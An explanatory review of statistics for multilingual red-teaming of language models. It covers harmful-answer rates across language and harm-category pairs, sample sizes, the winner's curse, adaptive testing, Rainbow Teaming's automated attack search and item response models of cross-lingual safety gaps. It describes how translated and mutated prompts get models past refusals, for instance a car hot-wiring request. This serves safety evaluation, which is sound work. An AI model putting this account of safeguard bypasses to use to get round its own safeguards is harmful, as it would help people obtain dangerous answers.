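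Comparing each pair with English gives each category its own baseline, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that switching to X triples the odds of a harmful answer (the number of harmful answers divided by the number of refusals) in two categories. A category with a 2% rate in English would rise to about 6%, and one with a 20% rate to about 43%. Although the odds triple in both, the difference is about 4 points in the first and 23 in the second, and the ratio is 2.9 in the first and 2.1 in the second. The difference therefore looks larger when the prompts are easy, and the ratio looks larger when they are hard.

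Comparisons between languages within one harm category are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between categories within one language. A list that ranks all the pairs together mixes both kinds of comparison. Before relying on such a list, the tester should at least have someone check, category by category, that complying with each prompt would break the rules.

### Translation after a refusal, in 79 languages

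*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, using a conditional measure that counted only requests answered safely in English. When these requests were translated, the mean rate of unsafe answers ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

Those rates are much higher than the ones Neuwinger and colleagues found with translated requests. But the two studies used different models, languages and measures, so by the standard of Chouldechova and colleagues, the gap is weak evidence about whether models have become safer.

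In Welo Data's study, the risk was concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across the models. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Yoruba, and in the Nilo-Saharan family than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the baseline rate of unsafe answers were 30%, odds that much higher would mean a rate of about 41% to 45%. Word order, the only grammatical feature tested, made no meaningful difference.

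Bad translation may be part of the reason. Migone reports that the shared ordering of the families is confounded with degenerate (broken) translations. If the software garbles text more often in some families, their high rates may come from the garbling, for example because the model no longer recognises the request as harmful. The ordering is therefore weak evidence about safety training. The differences between models in how exposed each family is are stronger evidence, since they were statistically significant and remained after every control Migone applied.

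Broken answers cause a similar problem. Neuwinger and colleagues calculate success rates only from answers they could score, and one model, Apertus-70B, got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts. Its 9% success rate in Amharic, compared with 21% in Bulgarian, is based on the minority of prompts where its answers could be scored, and those prompts may not be typical.

Migone also ranked the ten models by their conditional rates, using three schemes to account for English safety. All three schemes estimate the same quantity from identical model answers, yet nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the scheme. Some of these changes may be small, because models with nearly equal rates swap places easily. Still, publishing only one of the rankings would have given buyers a false impression of precision.

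A grid of pairs is likely to be less stable than a ranking of models, because each pair has far fewer prompts. Welo Data collected about 210,000 answers across ten models, 79 languages and 14 harm categories. That is an average of 19 answers per pair for each model, and some of the prompts were harmless.

Migone has a commercial interest in the subject. A January press release from Welo Data (2026) identifies Migone as the company's vice-president of research and innovation, and Welo Data sells multilingual training data and evaluations to AI developers. The company's report, *Global Security Blind Spots*, has the same main title as the paper and also covers 79 languages, so the paper may well use the same answers. The high bypass rates support the company's sales pitch, so other researchers should try to reproduce them. The finding about unstable rankings is easier to trust because it makes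 the company's own comparisons between models look less certain.

Testers can let readers check for this kind of instability by publishing four counts for each pair: the requests that succeeded in both languages, only in English, only in the other language, and in neither. Readers can then calculate all the single-attempt measures and see whether the same pair is worst on each.

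## How many tests each pair needs, and how to spend a limited budget

MultiJail has about 18 prompts per pair. If a model gives harmful answers to 3 of 18 prompts, the attack success rate is 17%, but a different set of 18 might have drawn one harmful answer or six. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 39%. In a grid that averages 15%, the pair could be one of the safer ones or one of the worst.

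### The uncertainty of a single pair

The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 3 harmful answers in 18, it starts below zero, which is impossible. For none in 18, it runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 18 prompts are enough to prove the pair perfectly safe. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data and found them too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

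They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which gave the 6% to 39% above. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes/no results. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of prompts and *z* = 1.96, the formula is:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The table applies it to pairs of different sizes. The last column relates to a second problem, which arises when a tester picks the worst pair.

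| Prompts per pair | Interval when about 17% of answers are harmful | Upper limit when none are | Typical top score among 180 pairs that all have a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6% to 39% | 18% | 33% |
| 50 | 8% to 29% | 7% | 22% |
| 200 | 12% to 23% | 2% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 15% to 19% | 0.4% | 13% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many prompts. With 200 prompts per pair, a tester can usually distinguish a pair with a 10% failure rate from one with a 25% rate, but not from one with a 13% rate.

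A pair with no harmful answers in 18 prompts may still be dangerous, since a true harm rate of 10% would produce that result 15% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, it takes 138 prompts without a harmful answer to halve the odds that it is 1%, and 458 to cut them to a tenth. By the same formula, 18 prompts without a harmful answer reduce the odds by only 9%.

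Rarer harms require more tests. A tester needs about 1,400 prompts with no harmful response to halve the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05%. For very rare and catastrophic harms, Kaur concludes that adding more ordinary prompts is hopeless. A better test would use attacks that often succeed on an unsafe model and seldom on a safe one, so that even a few failed attempts are informative.

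### Why the worst pair looks worse than it is

Suppose that all 180 pairs in a grid produce harmful answers at a true rate of exactly 10%, and the tester sends 18 prompts for each. About two times in three, the top pair will show a rate of 33% or more. About 27 pairs will show no harmful answers. The tester could then report one pair as the worst and 27 as safe, even though all 180 have the same true rate.

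Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It also occurs when pairs really differ, because the top-ranked pair is usually fairly exposed and also happened to be tested with unusually effective prompts.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same error on language model leaderboards. The study ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top model's first score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average, and a statistical correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. The correction repeatedly draws a smaller random set of tasks, ranks the models on it, and measures how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. It then scales this excess down to account for the full benchmark's larger size.

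The same random draws show how certain each model's rank is. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, 13 of 173 models form a leading group that the data can't put in order. A grid with 18 prompts per pair will usually have far larger unordered groups, so a tester should publish a range of plausible ranks for each pair. The method assumes that everything being ranked is tested on the same tasks. Matched prompts meet that condition only within one harm category, so the tester would have to draw prompts separately for each category.

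Correcting for the winner's curse can also push an estimate below the true value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found in simulations that the curse was largest with small samples and near-ties, but that some aggressive corrections overshot in those same cases. When one option was clearly ahead, correction was usually unnecessary.

### More answers or more prompts

A tester who has only 18 prompts for a pair might send each one ten times. This helps less than it seems to, because a pair's rate has two sources of chance variation. The model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and the tester might have chosen an easier or harder set of prompts. Repeating prompts reduces only the first kind. With *n* prompts and *k* answers to each:

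variance of the rate = (variance between prompts + variance between answers / *k*) / *n*

Suppose the true rate is 10% and the two sources contribute equally when *k* is 1.

| Test | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 prompts, 1 answer each | 18 | 7.1 points |
| 18 prompts, 10 answers each | 180 | 5.2 points |
| 180 prompts, 1 answer each | 180 | 2.2 points |

Even unlimited answers to the same 18 prompts would leave a standard error of 5 points. New prompts reduce the error from differences between prompts as well as from differences between answers to the same prompt, so they are a better use of the budget when the tester can afford to write and translate them.

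Repeated answers are more useful for comparing two results on the same prompts than for estimating a single rate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares pairs of models question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out, and most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation in each model's answers to the same question. On a benchmark of 164 programming questions, matching the questions and averaging several answers cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang compared models, not languages, but the same logic should apply to matched prompts, so repeated answers may help a tester more when comparing fraud in Thai with fraud in Hindi than when estimating the rate for fraud in Thai alone.

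Collecting several answers per prompt also makes each prompt's label more reliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested small open models and found that a single answer agreed with the verdict from many answers 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% when the models always chose the most likely next word, and 90.3% at the most random setting. The paper advises at least three answers per prompt.

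Repetition can also reveal a prompt that works almost every time. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4o mini the 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. The model refused most of them more than 95% of the time, but the team estimated a 0.9 probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time.

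### Correcting for many comparisons

A tester might check whether each pair is significantly worse than the grid's average. At the usual 5% level, 180 pairs with no real differences would produce up to nine false alarms on average. The Holm correction prevents most of these. It sorts the pairs by *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the pair were only average. To count as significant, the smallest must be below 0.05/180, the next below 0.05/179, and so on until one fails.

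With 18 prompts and an average rate of 10%, a pair would need eight harmful answers, or 44%, to pass the first step. A pair with a true rate of 30% would reach eight only about one time in seven. The correction makes a positive finding trustworthy, but in a small grid it will miss most of the pairs the tester is looking for, so a pair that doesn't reach significance may still be unsafe.

### Pulling small-sample estimates towards the mean

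Another remedy is to assume that an extreme rate from a few prompts is partly luck, and move it towards the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), which deals with the similar problem of small demographic groups, gives the standard formula:

adjusted rate = mean + [*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (observed rate − mean)

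Here *τ*² is the variance of the true rates across pairs, and *σ*² is the sampling variance of one pair's observed rate. The tester can estimate *τ*² by taking the variance of the observed rates and subtracting the variance that chance alone would produce.

Suppose the mean is 10% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. For a pair with 18 prompts, the fraction in brackets is about one-third, so an observed rate of 33% becomes an estimate of 18%. For a pair with 200 prompts, the fraction is about 0.85, and the estimate is 30%. In the grid where every pair has a true rate of 10%, the estimate of *τ*² would be close to zero and nearly all the apparent differences would disappear.

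Shrinkage gives better estimates on average but can hide a real outlier. The formula assumes that true rates follow a bell curve around the mean, but a grid may have 179 ordinary pairs and one that is far worse. If that pair was tested with only a few prompts, shrinkage will make it look much safer than it is. Adjusted rates are useful for deciding which pairs to test next, but a low adjusted rate is not a reason to stop investigating a pair that has already produced a dangerous answer.

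### A confirmation run

Testing the top pairs again with new prompts is the most convincing remedy. If the pair that scored 33% really has a rate of 10%, a second test with 200 prompts will probably give a rate between 6% and 14%.

The prompts have to be new, because if the first 18 happened to be unusually effective at getting past the safeguards, they will be just as effective the second time. The tester should write the new prompts in the same way as the old ones, decide how many to send before starting, and report only the new rate. Combining the old and new results would bring back part of the distortion from a lucky first set.

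### Equal shares or a broad screen

The simplest way to spend a budget is to give every pair the same number of prompts. This makes failure rates easy to interpret and compare, but it uses as many prompts on a pair where the model never fails as on one where it fails constantly.

A two-stage test uses fewer prompts on the safer pairs. Suppose one pair has a true rate of 30%, the other 179 have 10%, and the tester can send 3,240 prompts, or 18 per pair. The tester first sends ten prompts for each pair, 1,800 in total, and then divides the other 1,440 among the pairs that did badly.

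If "badly" means at least three harmful answers, about 13 pairs will advance to the second stage and get around 110 new prompts each. That is enough prompts to identify the 30% pair, but the pair has a 38% chance of never reaching the second stage. If two harmful answers are enough, the chance of missing the pair falls to 15%, but about 48 pairs will advance and each will get only 30 new prompts. A tester worried about missing a severe harm can use a lower threshold for that category or advance its pairs automatically.

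### Thompson sampling, step by step

The tester can also decide after every answer which pair to test next, for example by using Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) adapts this method to look for serious failures.

For each pair, the tester keeps a beta distribution, a curve that shows which failure rates are plausible given the results so far. Its average is (harmful answers + 1) / (tests + 2). The curve is wide after a few tests and narrows as more results arrive. The procedure then repeats four steps:

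1. Draw one plausible failure rate at random from each pair's curve.
2. Multiply it by the pair's severity weight.
3. Send a prompt for the pair with the highest product.
4. Add the result to that pair's counts.

In the invented example below, the tester has sent eight prompts for each of three pairs. Three prompts produced harmful answers for fraud in Thai, one for weapons in Swahili, and none for privacy in Hindi, so the average plausible rates are 40%, 20% and 10%. The severity weights are 1, 5 and 2, in the same order. Each cell shows the drawn rate and the product of that rate and the severity weight.

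| Round | Fraud, Thai | Weapons, Swahili | Privacy, Hindi | Pair tested | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45%, 0.45 | 12%, **0.60** | 5%, 0.10 | Weapons, Swahili | Refused |
| 2 | 38%, **0.38** | 6%, 0.30 | 14%, 0.28 | Fraud, Thai | Harmful |
| 3 | 41%, 0.41 | 15%, **0.75** | 8%, 0.16 | Weapons, Swahili | Harmful |
| 4 | 52%, 0.52 | 10%, 0.50 | 29%, **0.58** | Privacy, Hindi | Refused |

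After round 1, the average for weapons in Swahili falls from 20% to 18%. The harmful answer in round 3 raises it to 25%. This pair gets two of the four tests even though the model fails more often on fraud in Thai, because a harmful answer about weapons counts five times as much.

Privacy in Hindi is tested here because of an unusually high draw. After eight refusals, a rate of 29% or more is drawn only about one time in 20. These occasional high draws stop the tester from abandoning a pair too early, and they become rarer as refusals accumulate.

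### Learning from related pairs

An untested pair starts with a flat curve, meaning that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. In a grid with hundreds of pairs, the tester could use up much of the budget finding out that most of them are fairly safe. Results from related pairs can provide a better starting point. If the model has done badly on weapons in Zulu and on several other categories in Xhosa, weapons in Xhosa is worth testing early.

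Maji and Ghose Chowdhury do this with a regression that predicts each test's failure rate from its known features. In a grid, the features could be the language's family and script and the type of harm. The prediction then counts as a few imaginary tests. With a predicted rate *q* and a weight of *λ* imaginary tests, the average of a pair's curve becomes:

average = (1 + *λq* + harmful answers) / (2 + *λ* + tests)

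They set *λ* to 2, which gives the regression's prediction the weight of two imaginary test results. If the regression predicts 30% for weapons in Xhosa and 4% for another untested pair, the averages start at 40% and 27%, so weapons in Xhosa is likely to be tested first. After eight refusals each, the averages would fall to 13% and 9%, because real results soon outweigh the two imaginary ones.

However, such predictions favour pairs that resemble known weak pairs. The regression underestimates the risk of an isolated weak spot, such as one category failing in an otherwise safe language, until someone tests it. Every pair should therefore get some real tests, whatever its predicted risk.

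### How much adaptive testing saved in an airline test

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tried the method on 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o agent that handled bookings, cancellations and payments for an airline. The trials covered 70 scenarios, weighted by severity from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an irreversible action). Each strategy determined which recorded trials to reveal, and the researchers compared its total with that of an oracle, an imaginary tester who knows every result in advance.

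| Strategy | Share of the oracle's total, 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25% | 37% | 81% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 67% | 70% | Almost 100% |
| Highest failure rate × severity | 82% | 83% | Almost 100% |
| Thompson sampling with predictions | 86% | 90% | Almost 100% |

With 50 trials, Thompson sampling found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that the oracle found, compared with 25% for equal shares. Equal shares used 34% of its trials on scenarios that never failed in any recorded trial, while Thompson sampling used under 3%. But a much simpler rule, which usually picks the scenario with the highest failure rate times severity, reached 82%, so most of the gain over equal shares at this budget comes from using severity and past results. The regression's predictions made a significant difference only with 100 trials or fewer.

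Applying these results to language grids is an inference, and the gain there may be smaller for two reasons. First, the airline agent failed in about 43% of trials under equal shares, calculated from the paper's figures for failures per dollar, so a few trials were enough to find the bad scenarios. A well-protected model might fail on only 2% of direct requests, so a tester would see dozens of refusals before learning much about any pair. Second, the airline trials repeated identical scenarios, whereas each test in a grid should use a different prompt.

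The scoring also gives a strategy that triggers one irreversible mistake ten times the same score as one that finds ten different mistakes. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't mean finding a greater variety. A developer who already has ten harmful answers about weapons in Swahili would probably prefer the next one to come from a different pair, so a grid needs a cap on tests per pair or a lower weight for repeated finds.

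Kher and colleagues instead choose the prompt whose next answer should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts meet a chosen standard, such as a 95% refusal rate. On two benchmarks for agents, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than testing every prompt equally often. On JailbreakBench, it saved nothing at the 95% standard, because nearly all the prompts behaved alike and all needed many answers to show that they met it. With a standard of 80% or lower, it saved 54% to 84% of answers. For a grid, the equivalent goal would be to find which pairs exceed a maximum acceptable rate, and most tests would go to pairs near that limit.

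### Why a search for failures gives biased rates

Adaptive testing finds failures efficiently, but the resulting failure rates are misleading because it favors tests that are likely to fail. In the airline test, about 87% of the 50 trials chosen by Thompson sampling were failures, twice the rate when trials were divided equally. The 87% describes the trials the search selected, not the agent's overall failure rate.

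The recorded rate for a single pair can also be too low. Suppose a pair has a true rate of 20%, and the tester drops it if the first five prompts draw no harmful answers but otherwise sends 45 more. About a third of the time, the tester drops the pair and its recorded rate stays at 0%. Otherwise, the extra prompts bring the rate close to 20%. Averaged over many such tests, the recorded rate is about 14%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that this bias arises in a range of common methods because further testing corrects high early results but not low ones.

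The bias becomes harder to predict if the tester also uses the results to decide when to stop or which pair to report. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that the net bias can then be positive or negative. Ordinary confidence intervals are also affected, and *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) calculates by how much for several standard methods.

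The practical solution is to keep a random sample separate from the search. The tester chooses the same number of random prompts for every pair in advance, sends them all regardless of the results, and uses only those results for the published grid. With 3,240 prompts, the tester could send ten random ones for each of the 180 pairs, use 640 for an adaptive search, and save 800 to confirm the four worst pairs with 200 new prompts each. The random sample gives a fair average for the whole grid and rough rates for each pair. The search finds examples for developers to fix, and the confirmation run gives usable rates for the four worst pairs.

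### Rainbow Teaming and its Polish replication

Some automated methods look for at least one successful attack in every cell of a grid instead of measuring rates. The best known is *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024). Its grid, called an archive, combined ten harm categories with ten attack styles, and each of the 100 cells held the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

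At each step, the method takes a stored prompt and picks another cell for it, favouring cells that still lack an effective prompt. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, and the method discards the result if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, the target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the one drawn by the cell's current prompt. Whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer stays in the cell. A prompt that works in one category can therefore be the starting point for a prompt in another, and the method did better than versions that couldn't reuse prompts like this.

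After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts drew harmful answers from two small Llama models, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures describe the best attack found for each combination after a long search, not the share of harmful requests the models answered. Because nearly every combination had a working attack by the end, the archive is little help in finding the most exposed ones. A tester could add languages as another dimension, but the same limits would apply. A later variant, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps every prompt that meets a set standard, which gives developers more examples for safety training but still doesn't produce a random sample.

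Krasnodębska, Chrabąszcz and Kusa (2025), in *Rainbow-Teaming for the Polish Language*, call their work a reproducibility study, but they changed the method in a way that makes the results easier to interpret. They drew random combinations of 14 harm categories and ten attack styles, and had a Polish language model write a prompt for each. They kept no archive and did not repeatedly improve the prompts against a target. After filtering, they sent the same 18,656 harmful prompts, an average of about 1,330 per category, to every model.

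Attack success rates were under 1.5% for the PLLuM family, whose developers had included Polish attacks in its safety training. They were 20% to 32% for general Llama and Mistral models and 64% for the smaller of two Polish Bielik models. Because nobody had tuned the prompts against a particular target, these rates compare models more fairly than the scores of a Rainbow archive do. The drawback of PLLuM's protection was that its models refused 5% to 9% of harmless prompts, while the others refused under 1%.

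The breakdown within the grid is less reliable. In a manual check of 473 harmful prompts, only 43% had the intended attack style, so a rate for slang or role-play partly reflects prompts that don't use that style. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, both filtered the prompts and judged the answers. Its category labels often differed from a human reviewer's, and Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate in Polish than in English. Each category has more than a thousand prompts, so sampling error is small, but adding prompts wouldn't correct any systematic errors in Llama Guard's judgments.

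## Separating the effect of the language, the prompt and the pair

A pair can have a high rate because the language model is weak in general or in that language, or because the requests are hard to refuse in any language. There may also be a pair effect, meaning exposure beyond what the language and the requests each account for.

The invented grid from the first section contains a large pair effect. In English, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of fraud requests and 1% of weapons requests. In Swahili, the rates were 5% and 31%. The odds of a harmful answer about fraud were about 2.6 times as high in Swahili as in English. If the odds for weapons rose by the same factor, the rate would go from 1% in English to about 2.5% in Swahili, far below the 31% in the grid. But if the English weapons rate had been 15%, the same calculation would have predicted 31% in Swahili, and there would be no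 pair effect.

This calculation is fragile because an English rate of 1% in 100 requests comes from a single answer. It also treats the prompts as fixed, although their effectiveness varies widely. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested 363 prompts on four commercial models in English and Mexican Spanish, both as plain text and with images. Nine native speakers per language rated the answers. Attack success rates ranged from 11% to 41% across the models, yet the choice of prompt accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model. They estimate that a prompt one standard deviation more effective than average has almost six times the odds of success. *SHARP* (2026), an evaluation of social harms, also found that prompts explained more of the variation than models did.

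### The item response model

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to safety by treating language models as the students and safe answers as the correct ones. Each prompt has a difficulty, which is high if even fairly safe models tend to answer it unsafely, and a discrimination, which is high if it sharply separates safer models from less safe ones.

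Zhang and colleagues extended this approach to several languages in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026, revised in August). Their equation can be written as:

chance of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

*s* = *α* × (*θ* + *δ* − *β* − *γ* − *τ*)

| Symbol | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* | Model | General robustness against harmful requests |
| *δ* | Model and language | How much this model's robustness changes in this language |
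| *β* | Prompt | Hardness of the prompt, measured in English |
| *γ* | Language | Difficulty that the language adds to every prompt |
| *τ* | Prompt and language | Cross-lingual gap: extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| *α* | Prompt | Discrimination |

In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero. The table uses an invented example in which the prompt has a discrimination of 1 and a hardness of 0, the language has a difficulty of 0.3, the gap is 1.2, and *δ* is zero. It shows the rate of unsafe answers for a model with a robustness of 2 and a stronger one with a robustness of 4.

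| | *s*, robustness 2 | Unsafe, robustness 2 | Unsafe, robustness 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 − 0 = 2 | 12% | 1.8% |
| Other language, no gap | 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 | 15% | 2.4% |
| Other language, with the gap | 2 − 0.3 − 1.2 = 0.5 | 38% | 7.6% |

The gap raises the rate of unsafe answers by about 22 percentage points for the weaker model and 5 for the stronger one, but it multiplies the odds by 3.3 for both. Using *τ* therefore avoids much of the trouble with differences and ratios.

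A gap's effect on the odds still depends on the prompt's discrimination. At the study's average discrimination of 2.72, a gap of 1.2 multiplies the odds by 26. The equation also assumes that each prompt has the same discrimination in every language, which may be wrong. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted similar equations to translated tests of mathematics and general knowledge, using about 100 language models. The ranking of questions by difficulty was fairly similar across languages, but the ranking by discrimination was not. On the mathematics test, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. If the same is true of harmful requests, some of the gaps may be differences in discrimination between languages.

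### Anchor prompts and the prior

Adding 0.5 to the difficulty of Swahili and subtracting 0.5 from every Swahili gap leaves all the equation's predictions unchanged. The answers alone therefore aren't enough to determine whether Swahili is a hard language or whether each prompt happens to be harder in Swahili.

Zhang and colleagues resolve this with 40 anchor prompts, which seem to behave much the same in all the languages. They keep these prompts' gaps close to zero, so any change in the anchors' difficulty counts as the effect of the language. The other 275 prompts can have gaps.

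They also use a horseshoe prior, a starting assumption that most gaps are near zero and a few are large. It pulls small gaps strongly towards zero but barely changes large ones, so it is less likely than the shrinkage formula in the previous section to hide a real outlier.

The standard procedure for finding anchors left none once the team had excluded prompts that models almost always or almost never answered safely, because a prompt that was stable in one language often shifted in another. As a compromise, the team devised a method that picks relatively stable prompts, and tested it on simulated data where they knew which prompts had gaps. When half of the prompts had gaps resembling the real ones, 27% of the chosen anchors were wrong. When half had gaps that all made them harder, 60% were wrong, which is worse than picking prompts at random. Safety testers worry about just this kind of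 case, where many requests get past the safeguards more easily in a language and none less easily. Using the method there would count part of the prompts' effect as an effect of the language.

### English as the weakest language

The study covered 16 commercial language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most ran at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration received the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing about 1.9 million answers. Configurations of the same model behaved very similarly, so the effective sample for comparing models is closer to 16 than 61.

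English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations, and for 6 of the 16 models when the team used only one setting for each. This contradicts the usual finding that models are more vulnerable in low-resource languages. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* still reported that finding in August 2026.

The reversal is clearest in xAI's Grok models:

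| Grok models | English | Javanese | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 22.0% | 15.4% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| After removing blocked, invalid and uncomprehending answers | 22.3% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 12.5% |

Incomprehension therefore explains very little of the difference. Most of the difference comes from the Grok versions that answer without reasoning first. They gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the reasoning versions.

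Ford and colleagues found a similar overall pattern with human raters. Attacks succeeded 27.8% of the time in English and 22.6% in Spanish. The rate fell from 50.5% to 32.0% for Mistral's Pixtral Large and from 18.1% to 11.2% for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 11%, while Alibaba's Qwen Omni rose from 31.2% to 35.6%, the highest Spanish rate of the four. Different people rated the two languages, so stricter English raters could explain part of the overall drop, but not Qwen Omni's increase. In Zhang and colleagues' equation, this kind of difference between models belongs to *δ*, so applying a single correction for Spanish to every model would rank them incorrectly.

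Nobody has explained the reversal. Prompts written in English may become less effective when translated, as the jailbreak prompts in ROK-FORTRESS did. Zhang and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, partly because all the models received the same prompts but only some were weakest in English. They also found the reversal on XSafety, whose prompts were mostly written in Chinese first, so English authorship can't be the whole explanation there. They suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently, but they did not test this.

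### The largest gaps, and one prompt about car theft

A prompt can be harder to refuse in a particular language even if English is the weaker language overall. After allowing for the general effect of the language, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder to refuse in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages, including Bengali, so the gaps don't simply follow the amount of text available in each language. Models were also less consistent in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, more often refusing a prompt on one try and answering it on the next.

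Zhang and colleagues grouped the 100 largest gaps by harm category and concluded that the gaps cluster more in physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than in abstract ones, such as discrimination. The table shows some of the categories, which overlap.

| Category | Entries among the 100 largest gaps | Average gap of those entries |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 18 | 4.02 |
| Child abuse | 2 | 3.90 |
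| Fraud and deception | 10 | 2.78 |
| Weapons | 16 | 2.70 |
| Violence and incitement | 23 | 2.44 |
| Discrimination and injustice | 9 | 2.17 |
| Self-harm | 3 | 1.93 |

Theft ranks first because of a single prompt. A request about hot-wiring a car accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study, in Swahili, Bengali, Thai, Javanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian. Without those seven entries, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. Child abuse has only two entries, and one is a mistranslated prompt about selling drugs. The result for weapons is more convincing because it doesn't depend on either prompt. But the table covers only the largest gaps and doesn't show what share of each category's prompts had a large gap. A category with many prompts in MultiJail has more chances to appear in the table.

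The XSafety check supports the finding that gaps vary by type of prompt, as its largest average gaps were in goal hijacking and unsafe instructions. It can't settle whether theft and weapons are especially exposed, because it has no separate categories for them.

### What the translation audit found

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali, one for each language, rated 945 translated MultiJail prompts. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, so 11% had defects even though native speakers had done the translations.

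Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the largest gaps, compared with about two they would have expected if bad translations were spread evenly. In Bengali, the request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and "drugs" became "medicine". In Chinese, a request about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. These errors made the requests milder, so the high rates may show only that models answered a less harmful question.

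Across all the prompts, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps. The correlation was about −0.10 with automatic quality scores and only −0.01 with native speakers' ratings. The average gap was 0.58 for badly translated prompts and 0.13 for good ones, but there were too few bad ones to affect the correlation over the whole set. Translation errors matter more when ranking the worst pairs, because the ranking depends on the extreme gaps, where the errors are concentrated.

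Accurate translation doesn't always preserve what makes a request alarming. The native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and very large gaps, and found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them. Some contained American references, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers, which may seem less sensitive in a Bengali sentence. Cultural mismatch is a plausible cause of some gaps, but 30 examples with one reader per language are too few to establish how common it is.

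Large gaps also appear in tests that don't measure safety. Dhar and colleagues found that 48% of the questions on their mathematics test and 32% on their general knowledge test changed significantly in difficulty between languages, after allowing for the overall effect of each language. Swahili had the highest share of such questions on the knowledge test and tied with Telugu for the highest on the mathematics test. The models were all fairly small, but the result suggests that testers should expect many translated prompts to behave differently, whether or not safety training is the cause.

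### How reliable the labels were

GPT-5.2 judged the answers. Two people checked 300 of them and agreed with its safe or unsafe verdict 93% and 97% of the time. Agreement was good overall, but the check covered only 30 answers per language. The three models in the check had an average unsafe rate of about 12%, so a typical language would have about four unsafe answers, far too few to estimate how often the judge misses unsafe answers in Javanese.

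The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 9,450 answers, and each agreed with GPT-5.2 at least 94% of the time. The size of a prompt's gap was only weakly related to disagreement between the judges. However, the judges disagreed on 17.7% of the answers at the top of the list, compared with 9.8% for the rest, so the labels are least certain for the prompts most likely to identify a weak pair.

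### One shared ability across harms

Zhang and colleagues tested whether refusing different kinds of harm, such as fraud and weapons, involves separate skills. They used factor analysis, which finds a small number of hidden traits behind many correlated scores. Models that were safe in one of MultiJail's 18 categories were generally safe in the others, and one factor accounted for most of this pattern. After allowing for that factor, answers to prompts in the same category were barely more alike than answers to prompts in different categories.

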